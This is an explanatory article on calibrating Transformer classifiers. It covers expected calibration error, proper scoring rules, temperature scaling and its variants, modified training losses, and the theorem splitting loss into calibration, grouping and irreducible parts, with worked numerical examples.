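# Uncertainty-aware Transformers and the limits of post-hoc calibration

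## What does it mean for a Transformer's confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a spam filter marks a thousand emails as "90% likely spam", it is calibrated at that level when about nine hundred of them are spam. The idea is much older than neural networks. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so the forecaster's probabilities were slightly too low in that range. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so checking it requires a fair number of them.

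Calibration matters because people act on the probabilities a model reports. If a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss, the least harmful policy is to raise the alarm only when the probability of a real event exceeds 0.8. That rule works only if events assigned a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time.

Many text and image classifiers are Transformers, a type of neural network. There are two broad ways to make their probabilities more trustworthy. Post-hoc recalibration changes a trained model's output probabilities without changing the model. Temperature scaling, the best-known version, adjusts them using one number fitted on held-out data. An uncertainty-aware Transformer instead represents uncertainty in the model's weights, attention or output layer.

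### From tokens to a confidence

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer for machine translation. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it starts by turning each token into a vector (a list of 512 numbers in the original base model). Attention then mixes these vectors. From each token's vector the model computes three more, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using matrices that it learned in training. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key sets a weight, and the new representation of token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

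$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{new}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" can take in a good deal of "river" this way. A Transformer does this several times in parallel within each layer, and stacks many layers.

Transformers need only a small change to process images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. The model also uses one extra token that corresponds to no patch. A last layer converts this token's final vector, which represents the whole image, into one raw score per class.

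Those raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts "cat", and its confidence is the probability it gives to that prediction, 0.67. Doubling all three logits doesn't change the prediction, but it raises the confidence to about 0.87. Two models can therefore make the same predictions, and so have the same accuracy, while their confidences differ a lot.

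A large language model ends in a softmax, as a classifier does, but its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the probabilities are for which token comes next. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ also come from a softmax, which often causes confusion. They are mixing proportions among tokens, not probabilities that an answer is right.

### The top answer and the whole vector

The usual definition looks only at the predicted class. Write $\hat{Y}$ for that class, $\hat{P}$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the true class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

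$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of a hundred predictions with confidence 0.8, about eighty should be correct. A much stronger definition covers the whole probability vector $f(X)$ that the model outputs for an input $X$:

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = s) = s_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every output vector } s.$$

Among all the inputs that receive (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three classes should occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time. The definitions are equivalent only when there are two classes. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a driving example of why the difference could matter with three or more. One classifier outputs 0.9 for "no creature", 0.1 for "person" and 0 for "animal", and another swaps the last two numbers. A check of the top answer treats these outputs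 as identical, but a self-driving car might reasonably respond to them differently.

They also construct a three-class model that passes the weaker check but fails the stronger one. It outputs six different vectors equally often, always with a confidence of 0.6, and overall its top answer is right exactly 60% of the time. But when it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true probabilities are (0, 0.7, 0.3), so the first class never occurs even though the model gave it a 10% chance. Checking each class separately, a third definition called "classwise" calibration, doesn't detect this either, because the errors cancel there too.

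Papers use the term "top-label calibration" inconsistently. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses it as another name for the definition from Guo and colleagues. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) uses it for a stricter condition, which requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each class the model predicts. Most experiments measure calibration by the Guo definition.

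### Calibration error and its sign

Real confidences hardly ever repeat exactly, so researchers put predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare averages. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is the mean confidence there. Here is an invented set of ten predictions in two bins.

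| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.34, 0.38, 0.40, 0.42, 0.46 | 0.40 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. On average, the stated confidence is off by 20 percentage points. (The answer depends on how one draws the bins, which is one of several known flaws of the measure.)

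ECE takes absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Gaps in both directions can be large in practice. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with a mean confidence of 0.999 and got 55.6% of them right, a signed gap of about +0.44. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers combined token probabilities over short answers. SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, was underconfident on a different dataset, where 92.2% of its answers were correct but most of its confidences lay between 0.37 and 0.63.

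The sign of the gap tells an engineer whether to lower or raise the confidences, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Over all ten predictions in the table, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the signed gap is zero even though the ECE is 0.20. One of the models in *UniJev* (2026) had an accuracy of 0.792 and a mean confidence of 0.753, which suggests mild underconfidence, yet the few text answers to which it gave more than 0.95 were right only 70% of the time. One remedy, which *V-ECE* (2026) develops for two-class problems, is to report the overconfident and underconfident parts of the error separately. Applying the same split to the table gives 0.10 for each part. Sign conventions also vary between papers, and in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) a positive sign means *under*confidence.

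### Scores that reward the true probabilities

A model can be perfectly calibrated and useless. Suppose half of all emails are spam and a filter ignores its input and says "50%" every time. Its ECE is zero. For this reason researchers also use losses that depend on how well the probabilities tell one input from another. The two standard ones, for an output vector $p$ and a true class that $y$ marks with a 1 (and every other class with a 0), are

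$$\text{log loss} = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2.$$

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true class, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. The Brier score in this form runs from 0 to 2, and some authors halve it.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. To see why, let the true probabilities be $q$ and average each loss over the outcomes. As Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, set out, each average splits into a penalty for misreporting and a remainder that the report cannot affect:

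$$E[\text{log loss}] = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k} - \sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

$$E[\text{Brier}] = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \sum_k q_k(1 - q_k)$$

In both lines the first sum is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. Say the true chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who reports 70% expects a Brier score of 0.42 and a log loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). Reporting 90% raises these to 0.50 and 0.76.

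Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, the same forecaster would do best by announcing 100% instead of 70%, because the expected penalty would be 0.30 instead of 0.42. Log loss does have the property, even though it uses only the probability of the class that occurred. If the first of three classes occurs, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) score the same. But if the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), the second class will occur a fifth of the time, and the second forecast will then get a larger penalty because it gave that class a probability of only 0.1.

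### Two reasons to be unsure

None of these measures captures why a model assigns a particular probability. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish two sources of uncertainty with two questions. Will this coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili might say fifty-fifty to both. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance in the outcome and more data would not reduce it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a dictionary would remove it. If a two-class model outputs (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, those probabilities don't show which kind of uncertainty is present.

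The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than it sounds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes may overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added, so what looked like chance was due to a missing feature. Defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces is also a problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in some cases no amount of data from the model's usual source would remove the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind would. Similarly, more photographs of the outside of a sealed box won't show what is in it. The definition still works if "more data" can include data of a new kind.

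### Three kinds of test data

It also matters which inputs a calibration claim covers. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training and calibration data. For a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the standard example is the collection's held-out photographs.

Shifted data have the same possible answers but a different source, quality or mix of inputs. ImageNet-C, for example, consists of deliberately degraded ImageNet photographs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) used a version with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Even a badly degraded photograph of a terrier has a correct label, so the model's confidence can still be compared with its accuracy.

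When an input is unrelated to the training data, none of the model's classes is correct. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists as standard a test that shows house numbers from the SVHN dataset to a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The model can't be calibrated in the ordinary sense on these inputs, because its accuracy is always zero but a softmax over ten classes must give at least one class a probability of 0.1 or more. The most we can ask is that its confidence be lower on unrelated inputs than on real animals and vehicles, so that a threshold can detect the unrelated ones.

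### The dispute

Some researchers hold that a simple correction to a model's outputs is enough to calibrate it. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, and that fitting a single temperature was often the most effective correction among those they tried. Berta and colleagues design training with this later correction in mind, letting the network learn to tell the classes apart as well as it can and fixing the calibration afterwards. In the experiments of Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent image model, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

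Others hold that uncertainty must be represented inside the model. Gillis and Trappenberg write that post-hoc recalibration improves calibration on in-distribution data but gives the model no representation of what it doesn't know, so it can still assign high confidence to wrong predictions when the data change. The alternatives tend to need more compute, sometimes several times more. For instance, a deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained copies of a network, which multiplies the compute for both training and use by the number of copies. Gillis and Trappenberg consider the two approaches complementary.

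Some of the disagreement is about what the probabilities are for. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that if a system has to give an answer, it might not matter whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. The difference starts to matter when the system can abstain, pass the case to a person, or request more labels, since labels can reduce ignorance but not chance. The rest of the disagreement is about the data the model will be used on. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration could make a model's calibration worse on the most heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs.

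## How do temperature scaling and modified training losses correct confidence?

An overconfident network produces logits that are too far apart. Temperature scaling shrinks them after training by dividing them all by a single number. Label smoothing, entropy regularisation and focal loss are common changes to the training loss that keep the logits from growing so large.

### Temperature scaling step by step

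The engineer first sets aside labelled examples that the model did not train on. This calibration set can be the same held-out data that guided the choice of training settings. The engineer runs the finished model on it once, stores the logits, and searches for the temperature $T > 0$ that gives the lowest log loss on those examples when the probabilities are

$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

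From then on, the engineer divides every new input's logits by that $T$ before applying the softmax. The network's weights stay as they were. For logits of 4, 2 and 0 the probabilities come out like this:

| $T$ | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The prediction is "cat" in every row because dividing the logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest, so the model's accuracy stays the same. With three or more classes, though, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At $T = 1$, logits of (5, 0, 0) give 0.987 and logits of (4, 0, −20) give 0.982. At $T = 2$, the order flips, with confidences of 0.859 and 0.881.

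The search is easy if one works with $\beta = 1/T$. The average log loss over $n$ calibration examples, and its slope, are

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log \sum_k \exp(\beta z_{ik}) - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr], \qquad L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_k p_{ik}(\beta)\, z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr].$$

The slope of the loss in $\beta$ is the average logit under the model's own probabilities minus the average logit of the true class. Differentiating again gives the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in $\beta$, and the best $\beta$ is where the slope crosses zero. The loss also has a single minimum as a function of $T$, but it isn't convex in $T$. Berta and colleagues point out that most existing code searches over $T$ with a general-purpose optimiser and sometimes ends at a poor value. They instead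 use bisection to find where the slope is zero, repeatedly halving an interval that contains that point.

Suppose a hundred calibration images all have logits (4, 2, 0) for cat, dog and fox, and 67 are cats, 24 are dogs and 9 are foxes. The true class's logit averages 0.67 × 4 + 0.24 × 2 = 3.16. The model's weighted average is 2.00 at $\beta = 0$, which is too low, and 3.70 at $\beta = 1$, which is too high. At $\beta = 0.5$ it is 3.15, so the best temperature is very close to $T = 1/\beta = 2$. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the average log loss from 0.98 to 0.83.

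Fitting the temperature $T$ can go wrong even though it is a single number. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison on 1,365 classification tasks with tabular data. The code originally published with temperature scaling increased log loss by 0.028 on average, because of a convergence fault that its maintainers have since repaired. The paper's own version reduced log loss by 0.015. The fit can also fail if the model gets every calibration example right. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fit would push every confidence to 100% unless the code includes some smoothing.

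The "temperature" setting in chatbots uses the same formula as temperature scaling but has a different purpose. A chatbot usually draws its next token at random from the softmax probabilities, and the sampling temperature makes that draw more or less varied. People tend to choose this temperature by taste or by trial, without fitting it to how often answers are right, so turning it down to 0.7 doesn't calibrate the chatbot. The sampling temperature also affects which text comes out, whereas temperature scaling changes only the probability attached to the answer.

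### The 2017 result

Dividing logits by a temperature was already common in statistical physics and in training small networks to copy large ones, but Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use for calibration. They tried it on 19 pairings of a network with an image or text dataset, and ECE fell in 18. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it fell from 0.165 to 0.013. The exception was Reuters, a news dataset where ECE was already below 0.01.

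"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tested 19 networks, none of them Transformers, and concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". When each class was given its own scaling factor, the fitted factors came out nearly equal, so the extra parameters barely helped. The paper's claim that temperature scaling beat every other method on images is slightly too strong, because on photographs of cars a simple binning method had a lower ECE (0.017) than temperature scaling (0.024).

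### Methods with more freedom

A single temperature can calibrate a model perfectly in a simple case. Suppose a two-class model assigns each input a logit $z$ and converts it to a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the classes are equally common and their logits follow normal distributions with means $m$ and $-m$ and the same variance $v$, then by Bayes' rule the true log-odds of the first class are $2mz/v$. With $m = 2$ and $v = 8$, this equals $z/2$, so a temperature of 2 calibrates the model perfectly. If one class is more common, the log-odds gain a constant. If the variances differ, the log-odds also include a $z^2$ term, which neither a temperature nor an added constant can provide.

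Real logits don't follow bell curves exactly, which is one reason to consider corrections with more parameters. Platt scaling, from 1999, fits a slope and an offset for two classes, $\sigma(az + b)$. Vector scaling gives every class its own slope and offset. Matrix scaling replaces the slopes with a full matrix, $\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$, so that the logit for "fox" can affect the probability of "dog". Dirichlet scaling applies matrix scaling to the logarithms of the probabilities, with a penalty that keeps the offsets and the off-diagonal entries of $W$ small.

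| Method | What it fits | Parameters for $K$ classes | For 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one divisor | 1 | 1 |
| Platt scaling | a slope and an offset | 2 (two classes only) | – |
| Vector scaling | a slope and an offset per class | $2K$ | 200 |
| Matrix and Dirichlet scaling | a full matrix and an offset per class | $K(K+1)$ | 10,100 |
| Histogram binning | one value per bin | number of bins, per class | depends on the bins |
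| Isotonic regression | a rising step function | no fixed number, per class | grows with the data |

Calibration methods with more parameters need more calibration data. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-100, so matrix scaling fitted about two parameters per image, and the 110-layer network's ECE rose from 0.165 to 0.255. The structured matrix scaling paper found that matrix scaling without a regularization penalty also raised the log loss of five CIFAR-100 networks, by between 8 and 38. Guessing uniformly among the 100 classes gives a log loss of 4.6, so the scaled networks did far worse than guessing.

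Guo and colleagues thought that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with a penalty. Berta and colleagues showed that a well-designed penalty can prevent this, at least for a hundred classes. They first fit a temperature, then fit the matrix on top of it with penalties that grow with the number of parameters and weaken as calibration examples accumulate. With little data, the result stays close to temperature scaling. Their method beat temperature scaling on all five CIFAR-100 networks, but by varying margins. On the deep network DenseNet, it reduced log loss by 0.970, compared with 0.961 for temperature scaling. On the small, old LeNet, the reductions were 0.273 and 0.134. Guo and colleagues' 2017 conclusion therefore still holds reasonably well for deep networks, where temperature scaling alone gave nearly all of the improvement.

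A later benchmark from the same group supports this on a larger scale. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked methods by how much each improved the Brier score. In the 20 multi-class image experiments, some of them with vision Transformers, the penalised matrix method beat about 95% of its competitors on average. Matrix scaling without a penalty and Dirichlet scaling barely improved on temperature scaling across the benchmark. (The group was testing its own method here, though it has released the data and code.)

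Histogram binning and isotonic regression correct confidence without assuming a formula. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions among calibration examples in the same bin. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the outcomes by minimizing squared error, which also determines where the steps fall. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) notes that their flexibility makes both methods prone to overfitting when calibration data are limited. Isotonic regression can also output a probability of exactly zero, which makes the log loss infinite if that class then occurs. With more than two classes, the usual approach fits one curve per class and rescales the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted class and lower accuracy.

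In CalArena, a version of isotonic regression that joins the steps with straight lines beat the standard version, and smooth methods generally beat binning. With about a thousand labelled examples, temperature scaling is probably the safest choice. A penalised matrix is worth trying with more data, or when the errors seem to differ between classes.

### Losses that hold confidence down

Guo and colleagues suggested that networks become overconfident because, once they classify nearly all of their training examples correctly, they can still reduce their training loss by raising their confidence in those examples. That extra confidence isn't justified on new data. In one training run, error on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse.

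Label smoothing removes the incentive by changing the target. Instead of a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the network trains towards

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\varepsilon)\, y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, label smoothing sets the target to 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the true logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.955/0.005)$, or about 5.3. A wider gap increases the loss, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

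Entropy regularisation keeps the ordinary targets and adds a bonus for spread-out probabilities:

$$L_{\text{ER}} = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. The entropy $H$ is largest when all classes are equally likely, and a typical $\alpha$ is 0.1.

Focal loss, which comes from object detection, multiplies the log loss by a weight that shrinks as the network gets an example right:

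$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y.$$

Under focal loss with $\gamma = 3$, an example at $p_y = 0.5$ contributes about 800 times as much to the loss as one at $p_y = 0.9$, compared with under 7 times as much under log loss. Raising $p_y$ from 0.9 towards 1 on an easy example therefore reduces the focal loss very little.

None of these losses is a proper scoring rule. If an event has a true chance of 80%, the forecast that minimises the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is about 0.59. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, prove that focal loss is equivalent to first raising the confidence by a fixed formula (here, from 0.59 to 0.80) and then applying a proper loss. A network that minimises focal loss is therefore underconfident on its training data. This helps because networks tend to be more overconfident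 on new data than on training data, so the two errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on $\gamma$ and on the dataset, since the loss doesn't measure how much overconfidence increases on new data.

### When every model gets its own temperature

These losses improve the calibration of a network's raw outputs. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the losses still help after temperature scaling. They trained the same network five times with each loss, on three image datasets and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts in twenty categories, and then fitted a temperature for each trained model. The table gives the mean ECE before and after fitting.

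| Dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

Ordinary log loss had the worst ECE on every dataset before temperature scaling and the best or equal best afterwards, except on 20 Newsgroups, where a fourth method, which penalises the size of the logits directly, ended with a lower ECE (0.027). Focal loss also reduced accuracy at the strengths Wang and colleagues used, most of all on 20 Newsgroups, where it fell from 73% to 59%. They chose each loss's strength by its ECE *before* temperature scaling, so a weaker setting might have done better afterwards. In their label-smoothing runs, stronger smoothing generally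 left a higher ECE even at the best possible temperature.

Wang and colleagues argue that the modified losses discard information. They measured how hard each image was by the point in training after which the network always classified it correctly. Under log loss, the largest logits covered a wide range. Label smoothing squeezed them into a narrow band where easy and hard images overlapped, and no single temperature can separate examples that have the same logits. They also tried the opposite of focal loss, with a weight of $(1+p_y)^\gamma$ that makes overconfidence worse. After temperature scaling, it gave a lower ECE than log loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it didn't help on the other two datasets.

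Later work mostly agrees that temperature scaling reduces the differences in ECE between training methods. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) compared eight methods, whose ECEs on the CIFAR datasets ranged from 0.022 to 0.063 before temperature scaling and from 0.005 to 0.011 after it. The results for log loss were more mixed. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, focal loss had a log loss of 0.157, compared with 0.197 for ordinary training, but temperature scaling removed almost all of that advantage (0.157 against 0.158). On CIFAR-100, focal loss kept about a third of its advantage after scaling. On 20 Newsgroups, label smoothing still had a much lower log loss than ordinary training after scaling, at 0.636 against 0.731.

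That last result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found label smoothing worse on the same dataset. But they measured ECE, whereas log loss also depends on how well a model tells the classes apart. A modified loss can teach a network to separate the classes better even if it makes the network no easier to calibrate. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it leaves refinement error (the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration) unchanged. Horowitz and Gal had this in mind when they designed their method, which penalises a network for giving different probabilities to training examples with similar internal representations. The penalty targets errors that differ between neighbours, so its benefit should add to that of temperature scaling, which removes the overconfidence that all examples share. After a temperature was fitted to both, their method still had a lower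 log loss than ordinary training in all eleven settings.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of network, but there is some evidence from Transformers. A large study that included them, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), found that no modified loss consistently beat log loss after recalibration. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports an initial ECE of 0.056 for a vision Transformer on ImageNet. Training with MDCA, a penalty that pushes average predicted probabilities towards class frequencies, raised the ECE to 0.108. The paper's own post-hoc method, which adjusts the temperature for each input, lowered it to 0.005.

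Modified losses still make sense when no labelled examples can be spared for a calibration set. Kalampalikis and colleagues offer another option, which is to train the calibrator together with the network, on the same data and with the same loss, but with a lower learning rate. In the simplest version, the network's own last layer acts as the calibrator, so nothing has to be added to the network. It is a little surprising that this works, because overconfidence comes from the gap between training data and new data. Perhaps slower learning in the last layer keeps the logits from growing so fast. On three image datasets, the jointly trained calibrators mostly matched or beat the same calibrators fitted afterwards. The main exception was matrix scaling on CIFAR-10, which did better when fitted on held-out data.

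## Which errors can no adjustment of the outputs remove?

Post-hoc recalibration uses only a model's outputs. If a model gives two patients the same probabilities, any recalibration gives them both the same new probabilities, even if one patient is at much higher risk. Some of a model's loss therefore remains after any recalibration, and a short theorem shows which part.

### Splitting the loss in two

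Take all the inputs that receive the same output vector from a model $f$, and let $C$ be how often each class occurs among them. If a thousand images receive (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and 600 are cats, 300 are dogs and 100 are foxes, then $C$ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For any proper scoring rule, the average loss over all inputs, or risk, splits into two parts:

$$\text{Risk}(f) = \underbrace{E[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

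$d$ is the penalty for misreporting, and $e$ is the loss that remains when the report is right. For the Brier score and log loss, $d$ and $e$ are the two sums given earlier, with $C$ as the true probabilities. Frederick Sanders introduced this split for the Brier score in 1963, and in 2009 Jochen Bröcker extended it to proper scoring rules in general.

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues prove that the second part is the lowest risk that any function of the outputs can reach:

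$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f),$$

where $g$ can be any function that turns one probability vector into another. The argument is short. A function $g$ has to give the same new vector to all the inputs that share an output. The classes occur among those inputs with frequencies $C$, and a proper scoring rule has its lowest expected value when the report equals the true frequencies. So the best $g$ replaces each output with its $C$, which removes the calibration error and leaves $E[e(C)]$.

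No function of the outputs can therefore improve a perfectly calibrated model. The theorem also suggests estimating the two parts by fitting a recalibration and comparing the loss before and after. The drop in loss estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error. A limited recalibration, such as temperature scaling, may leave some calibration error in the remaining loss.

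### Two hidden groups

Refinement error has two parts of its own. Let $Q$ be the true class probabilities given everything in the input. Then

$$E[e(C)] = \underbrace{E[d(C, Q)]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[e(Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Grouping loss arises when inputs with different true probabilities receive the same output. Irreducible loss comes from chance in the outcome, and even a model that reported $Q$ exactly would have it.

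Suppose a model gives every alert from a monitoring system a 0.9 probability of being real. Half of the alerts come from sensor A, whose alerts are real 95% of the time, and half come from sensor B, whose alerts are real 55% of the time. Overall, 75% of the alerts are real, so the best recalibration changes every 0.9 to 0.75. The table uses the single-outcome Brier score, $(p - y)^2$ with $y = 1$ for a real alert, which is half the two-class score defined earlier. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) splits this single-outcome score in the same way.

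| | 0.90 for every alert | 0.75 for every alert | 0.95 for A, 0.55 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 0.0500 | 0.0875 | 0.0475 |
| Sensor B | 0.3700 | 0.2875 | 0.2475 |
| Average | 0.2100 | 0.1875 | 0.1475 |

Recalibration removes the calibration error, $(0.90 - 0.75)^2 = 0.0225$, which lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.1875. The remaining score includes 0.04 of grouping loss, which only a model that can tell the two sensors apart would remove. The other 0.1475 is irreducible.

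After recalibration the expected calibration error is zero, yet the model is underconfident by 0.20 about sensor A and overconfident by 0.20 about sensor B. For sensor A, the recalibration made things worse, because 0.90 was closer to the truth than 0.75. (The value 0.75 is also right only for this mix of alerts.)

The 0.04 is grouping loss if the input includes which sensor raised the alert, because a better model could use that information. Otherwise, it is irreducible until someone adds the missing field. Tasche describes grouping loss as a gap between the information available and the information the calibration uses. There is no gap if the model's scores rank inputs in the same order as their true probabilities, because an increasing function can then turn each score into the right probability.

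A network computes its outputs to many decimal places, so two different photographs hardly ever receive exactly the same vector. Under the theorem, $g$ could in principle map each photograph's vector to the right probabilities, which would reduce the grouping loss to zero. But nobody could learn that function from a calibration set, which would contain at most one label for each output. In practice, researchers group inputs with nearly equal confidence and estimate how much the true probabilities vary within each group.

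The limit applies only to functions of the outputs. A different model can go below it, and so can a method that also uses the input, such as one with a temperature that varies by input. An uncertainty-aware Transformer could therefore remove errors that temperature scaling can't, but only if its outputs distinguish inputs that an ordinary Transformer's outputs don't.

### What grouping loss costs

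Suppose again that a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss, so acting on an alert does less harm than ignoring it only when the alert's probability of being real exceeds 0.8. If every alert is reported with a probability of 0.9, the operator acts on all of them. A quarter are false, so the average harm per alert, counting a miss as 1, is 4 × 0.25 = 1.00. After recalibration to 0.75, the operator ignores every alert, and the average harm falls to 0.75. An operator who knew the true probabilities would act only on sensor A's alerts, and the average harm would be 0.375.

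Miscalibration therefore adds 0.25 to the loss here, and grouping loss adds 0.375. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss from bad probabilities this way for two-class decisions in general. It proves that recalibrating and then applying the usual threshold is the best policy based on the outputs alone. If the true frequency rises with the model's score, moving the threshold works just as well, but it requires the same calibration data.

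With a threshold of 0.5, neither error would affect the decision in this example, because the probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55 all lead to the same action. The size of the grouping loss therefore doesn't determine how much it worsens decisions, which depends on whether the true probabilities within a group fall on different sides of the threshold. For this reason, Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the harm instead of an exact value. In text classification experiments, they used these bounds to identify the cases in which further training improved decisions more than recalibration did. They also suggest a less demanding option called multicalibration, which adjusts the probabilities so that they are correct within many subgroups of inputs as well as on average.

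### Looking for grouping loss in real networks

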